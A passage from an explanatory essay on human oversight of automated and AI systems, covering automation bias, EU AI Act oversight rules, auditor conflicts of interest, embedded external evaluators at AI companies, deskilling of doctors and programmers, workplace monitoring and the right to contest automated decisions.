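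The idea does not excuse every operator. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a show on her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, but prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver failed at her job, and Uber had made that failure more likely by relying on one person to stay alert in a car that usually drove itself.

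Who is blamed for an error also affects whether anyone prevents the next one. Suppose a company could avoid $200,000 of damage a year by halving each reviewer's workload, at a cost of $80,000. If the company pays for the damage, the change is worthwhile. If its only expense is $30,000 to replace the reviewer who is blamed, it saves money by leaving the workload unchanged.

Still, holding reviewers accountable for their decisions can help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors of this kind when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Participants could check the aid against other, more reliable information. Accountability may not help reviewers who lack the time or information to make such checks.

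### Human oversight as a legal requirement

Many governments have responded to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. It argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

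Suppose a city is considering software that would wrongly accuse 1,000 families a year of benefit fraud. The council would reject the software on its own, but approves it on the condition that caseworkers can overrule it. If caseworkers reverse 10% of the false accusations, 900 families are still wrongly accused, and the oversight requirement has left them worse off than a rejection would have. If the city would have bought the software anyway, the same requirement spares 100 families. The second flaw Green identifies is therefore serious only where oversight changes the decision to adopt, which is hard to tell from a policy's text.

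Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. To test oversight of the fraud software, the city could plant false accusations among real cases and count how many of them the caseworkers reverse.

The European Union's AI Act takes the approach Green criticises, though with more detail than most policies. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and the management of workers. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

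- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

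These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. For systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the law into procedures.

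Those standards could matter a lot because Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since training did not stop the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial from following bad recommendations. Requiring companies to test their overseers with planted errors would answer much of Green's criticism, whereas requiring only a training certificate would not.

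### Why auditors keep their distance

An overseer may also see an error but have reasons not to report it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it, so a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred accountants from selling most other services to the public companies they audit.

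*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much such arrangements can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Later, it also paid auditors for accuracy.

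Under the old rules, auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay.

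An AI company that uses its models to check its other models has a conflict of interest similar to the factories'. The reviewing model earns no fee, but the company decides how strict it is, what information it gets, which results to publish and whether anyone acts on its flags. A manager who wants to release a product on time could weaken the check even if the model is unbiased.

Another company's model might catch errors that the company's own model would miss, but using it would not remove this conflict, because the same managers would still control the process. An outside auditor with no financial stake might use the company's own model to search millions of records, and so miss whatever that model misses. A review can therefore be independent of the company's interests without being independent of its models' errors, or the reverse.

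### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators had little freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers needed the company's written approval before publishing their work. When the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the report.

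In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices under different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR in October. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements, using EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

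| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
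| Another limit | Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

In all three arrangements, the evaluators can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. These redactions can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

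The limit on what Transluce can publish about internal models could also keep the most important findings from the public. If OpenAI considered a model too dangerous to release, Transluce could not publish its results on that model. It can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public would have to rely on the committee.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx notes that only two of the four evaluators seem free to interview employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Interviews can reveal problems an evaluator would not know to look for. If an employee who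 is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive, which might discourage employees from raising complaints.

OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that attackers could use. A right to redact only such secrets is much better than OpenAI's earlier power to approve or reject a whole report.

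Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

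That last point weakens Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to bank examiners. Examiners work for a government agency with legal powers, and a bank can't make them leave. Stricter rules on personal ties might be hard to meet for now, because few people know how to evaluate advanced AI systems and many of them have worked together. Excluding everyone with such ties could mean replacing a reviewer who has a conflict of interest with one who misses more errors.

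Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a more familiar conflict of interest because Anthropic pays it to evaluate Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and the Gujarat experiment supports that view. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models, so the evaluators it hires do not become a crumple zone for blame.

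Outside auditing will soon be more common. Reuters (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against. The commitments are voluntary, so a company could withdraw.

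### Losing the ability to check

Auditors and overseers need to recognise good work, and reliance on AI may weaken that ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when doctors used to this software worked without it.

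Four Polish centres introduced the AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
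| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never used AI. If detection also fell by four points at such centres over the same winter, only two points of the drop would be left to explain. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced the software, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired.

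The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it arrived, although such software has generally raised detection in randomised trials. The drop could be due to chance, or the patients or working conditions could have changed.

The study also can't distinguish lost skill from a lapse in attention. Doctors who expect the software to draw a box around an adenoma may search less actively and might recover within days of working without it. If they have lost the ability to recognise adenomas, they would need retraining. Regular sessions without AI could help in both cases and would show which problem a clinic has.

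If the effect is real, it complicates Tao's advice to do the work yourself and use AI as the critic. The Polish doctors worked that way, holding the camera, searching the bowel and making the decisions while the software pointed out what they might have missed. Using AI as a critic may protect people's skills only if they see its comments after reaching their own judgement.

In a newer programming study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance.

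Those results are worrying for review, because programmers who supervise AI have to find errors. But participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it had written, did much better than those who handed over the task. The quiz came straight after the session, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

AI can also teach the people who use it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from AI. Those who did resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. When the software went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, which suggests they had learned from it. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study likewise became more accurate without AI as they gained practice.

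These studies cover different work, but they fit a plausible pattern. People seem to learn when they still attempt the task and can compare their answer with a better one, and learn little when AI takes over the part they needed to practise. The support agents had to decide whether a suggestion suited the customer, but a person who approves finished reports all day may get neither practice nor feedback.

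Grifski raised the longer-term risk that people never acquire the skill. Tate and Yang describe organisations where expert reviewers burn out while junior colleagues lose their jobs or never get hired. If the experts leave, less experienced staff who trust AI more may replace them.

### Asking authors to explain their work

The theoretical computer science conference STOC 2027 is trying a direct test of understanding by requiring every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it is now much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and referees may use AI. Each author can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

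The video, like the expert-level talk that Tao would require, is meant to show that an author understands the paper, whereas an automated check is meant to find errors. The video also gives readers someone to question about the work.

An author could read out a script written by AI, so a good video is weak evidence of understanding. Answers to a few unexpected questions in a live conversation would be harder to fake, but live conversations would take far more of the referees' time. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years, so even watching a ten-minute video for each would take about 280 hours. The rule may do more good by discouraging authors who know that they could not explain their paper and do not want their names on a bad attempt.

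### When the reviewer watches the worker

A tool that finds errors in people's work also produces a record of who made them. Penda used such records to coach its clinicians and show them how they ranked. Another employer could use the same records to decide whom to dismiss.

Such monitoring is already common. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for the OECD. In the United States, 90% said their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 40% in Japan. Much of this software is simple, such as a program that records working hours. Language models can go further, because they can read every email or listen to every call, while a supervisor might check only a few.

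The evidence does not suggest that watching people more closely makes them work better. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples of workers and found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitoring had small correlations with higher stress (0.11) and lower job satisfaction (−0.10). These are averages over many kinds of monitoring, most of them older than today's AI, so some systems may be helpful and others very harmful.

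People also react differently to being monitored by a machine than by a person. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Schlund and Zitek asked participants to suggest ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored them. More than 30% of those monitored by AI criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person, and the AI group produced fewer ideas. In another of their experiments, the difference in reactions largely disappeared when people learned that the AI would give them feedback to help them improve, not evaluate them. How the employer uses the results may matter more than the software.

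Automated review has an advantage in fairness because it can check everyone's work by the same procedure. Suppose two workers each make errors in 10% of their work, and a manager checks ten items from each. Each worker has a 35% chance of showing no errors and a 26% chance of showing two or more, so one may get a bonus and the other a warning by chance. Software that checks 1,000 items from each would find nearly equal error rates.

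Checking more work does not remove the software's consistent errors. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of most people's sound work, but 15% for people writing in their second language. A second-language writer who produces 200 sound items a month would get 30 false flags a month instead of 20. A ranking based on flags would put that person below an equally good colleague, and a larger sample would make the ranking look more certain.

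### The right to contest a verdict

A worker can challenge a wrong verdict only if they know the reasons for it. Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly with scores from a private company's software, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The company kept its formula secret, so teachers could not check whether it had calculated their scores correctly. In 2017, a federal judge allowed their constitutional challenge to proceed. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

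European law goes further by restricting decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone. Where the General Data Protection Regulation permits such decisions, it usually gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the result. Companies can try to satisfy such rules by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. The case illustrates Green's criticism, although here a court tested whether the oversight was real.

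The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the company must reply in writing within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, so there is little evidence yet on how well they work. Once its postponed duties apply, the AI Act will also require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system on them.

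An appeal also has to reach someone with more information than the original reviewer had. If software marks a courier as slow, the courier might explain that a bridge was closed. A manager who sees only the software's score would probably uphold it, while one who looks at the map could correct it. The company should also count successful appeals, since a hundred couriers with the same complaint may have found a fault in the software.

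Human supervisors are also imperfect. Some have favourites, and many leave no record of why they gave a poor rating. An employer can test software by giving it the same work under different names, which is difficult to do with a manager. Some people may prefer a machine. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. When applicants could choose, 78% picked an interview with AI over one with a human recruiter. Human recruiters still decided whom to hire, so the result is weak evidence of how people would feel if AI made the decision.

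Without AI review, many workers would get no review at all. Penda's clinical officers often have no doctor to consult, and few small firms can pay an expert to read every contract they sign. An automated check that costs less than a dollar could help these people a lot. They can have that help without surveillance by their employer if the tool shows its comments only to the person doing the work. The employer would then know less about individual mistakes, but could still audit a random sample of finished work to see whether quality was improving.
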